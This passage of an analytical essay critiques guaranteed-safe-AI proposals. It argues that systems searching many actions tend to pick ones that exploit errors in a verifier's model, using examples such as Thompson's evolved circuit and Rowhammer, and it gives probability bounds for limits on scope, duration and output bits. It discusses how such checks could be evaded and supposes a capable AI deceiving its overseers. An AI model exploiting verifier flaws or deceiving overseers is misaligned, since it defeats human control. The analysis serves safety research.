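In the sum of doubts, the chance that the specification is wrong belongs with the doubt about the assumptions, because one of those assumptions is that the specification means what people intended. Better checkers don't reduce this chance, and for a complicated specification it is likely to be far larger than one in a million.

### When the system searches for the best action

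So far we have treated the chance of a false assumption as a fixed number. That is reasonable for the automatic brake, which has only two actions and doesn't look for others, but doubtful for a system that compares many actions and picks the one that scores best.

Suppose a route planner takes the fastest road it can prove safe. Snow covers the whole region, and the planner's model is right about nearly every road but treats one icy road as dry. A car can stop sooner on a dry road, so the proof permits a higher speed on the icy road, and the planner picks it because of the error. The opposite mistake does no harm, since the planner avoids a road that its model wrongly treats as icy and therefore slow.

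Suppose the model wrongly approves one action in a thousand, these errors are independent, and each error makes the action look better than the rest. The system then chooses a wrongly approved action whenever its search includes one.

| Actions compared | Chance of choosing a wrongly approved action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. An engineer who tested it on randomly chosen actions would report an error rate of 0.1%, but that rate would be badly wrong for a planner that compared 10,000 actions.

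A sound overapproximation avoids this problem completely, because no harmful action can pass the check, however long the search runs. But it is hard to know that the model is sound, because a single exception is enough for a search to find a harmful action that passes.

Experiments with electronic circuits show how easily a search can find exceptions. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to configure a programmable chip to distinguish a low tone from a high one, testing each candidate on the real chip. Some cells in the resulting circuit had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held their values constant. These cells apparently influenced the rest of the circuit through physical effects that a digital description of the chip omits. Bird and Layzell's search, which turned circuit-board tracks into a radio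 receiver, also exploited physics that a normal circuit model would leave out.

Both searches kept random changes that improved a score measured on real hardware, without using any knowledge of physics. A search that runs only inside a model can't discover unmodelled physics this way, but it can still find actions that are acceptable in the model and not in reality, as the route planner does.

The false Collatz proof is recent evidence that AI can help find flaws in formal systems as well, but it doesn't show that AI systems do so unprompted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike in faults found in Lean's checkers and other proof assistants as AI models got better at finding bugs. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a fault unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. His experience is reassuring about current agents and proofs in Lean, but it is little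 evidence of how a more capable system would behave if it had something to gain from deceiving its overseers.

An AI that searches for unusual plans undermines tests as well, since it is likely to create situations that the tests didn't cover. A proof at least rules out every failure that its model represents correctly, so the search can lead to a failure only where the model, the specification or the proof is wrong.

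### Limits on capability, scope and duration

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI propose to contain only AI of limited ability. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the method for systems that could greatly help criminals cause large-scale harm but couldn't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. She also restricts the method to well-understood fields that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, and would accept short-lived guarantees.

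The limit on capability gives less protection than it seems to. Thompson's circuit and the Rowhammer attack on computer memory both relied on already known physics that the usual models left out. An AI that has read the relevant textbooks could do the same without discovering anything. The condition "by computation alone" gives more protection. An AI that can't experiment on the real hardware doesn't get the feedback that guided the evolutionary searches, and its overseers can prevent such experiments more easily than they can measure its knowledge of physics.

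Limits on an AI's scope and duration work by reducing the number of plans it can choose from. If each of N plans has at most a probability δ of exploiting an error in the model, the probability that any of them does is at most N·δ, however cleverly the AI chooses. A controller with ten possible actions at each step has 100 plans for two steps and 10²⁰ plans for twenty. If δ is one in a million, the bound is one in 10,000 for two steps, but for twenty steps it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

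Ammann describes a simplex design in which looking two steps ahead can be enough. The verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still return the machine to safety after those steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over. The risks still accumulate over repeated approvals, as they do when a model may err at every step. The design also requires a backup that can undo what the advanced controller has done, so it could suit a chemical plant that can shut down safely, but not an AI that sends emails.

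A narrow scope also lets engineers test each option. If a pump has 20 settings, they can try every one on the real pump, which reduces δ as well as N. They can't do this for a system that writes its own plans in ordinary language.

The same calculation applies to the proposal to limit how much an AI can communicate. An AI that must either give a provably unique answer or decline has two options, so the bound is only 2δ. Ammann would also allow a less strict version, in which the AI chooses among several correct answers but the information in its choice stays below a limit. A limit of k bits permits 2ᵏ options. Ten bits permit 1,024 options, so δ has to be about one in a million to keep the bound near one in a thousand. With 20 bits, roughly the information in four random letters, the AI has about a million options, and δ has to be about one in a billion.
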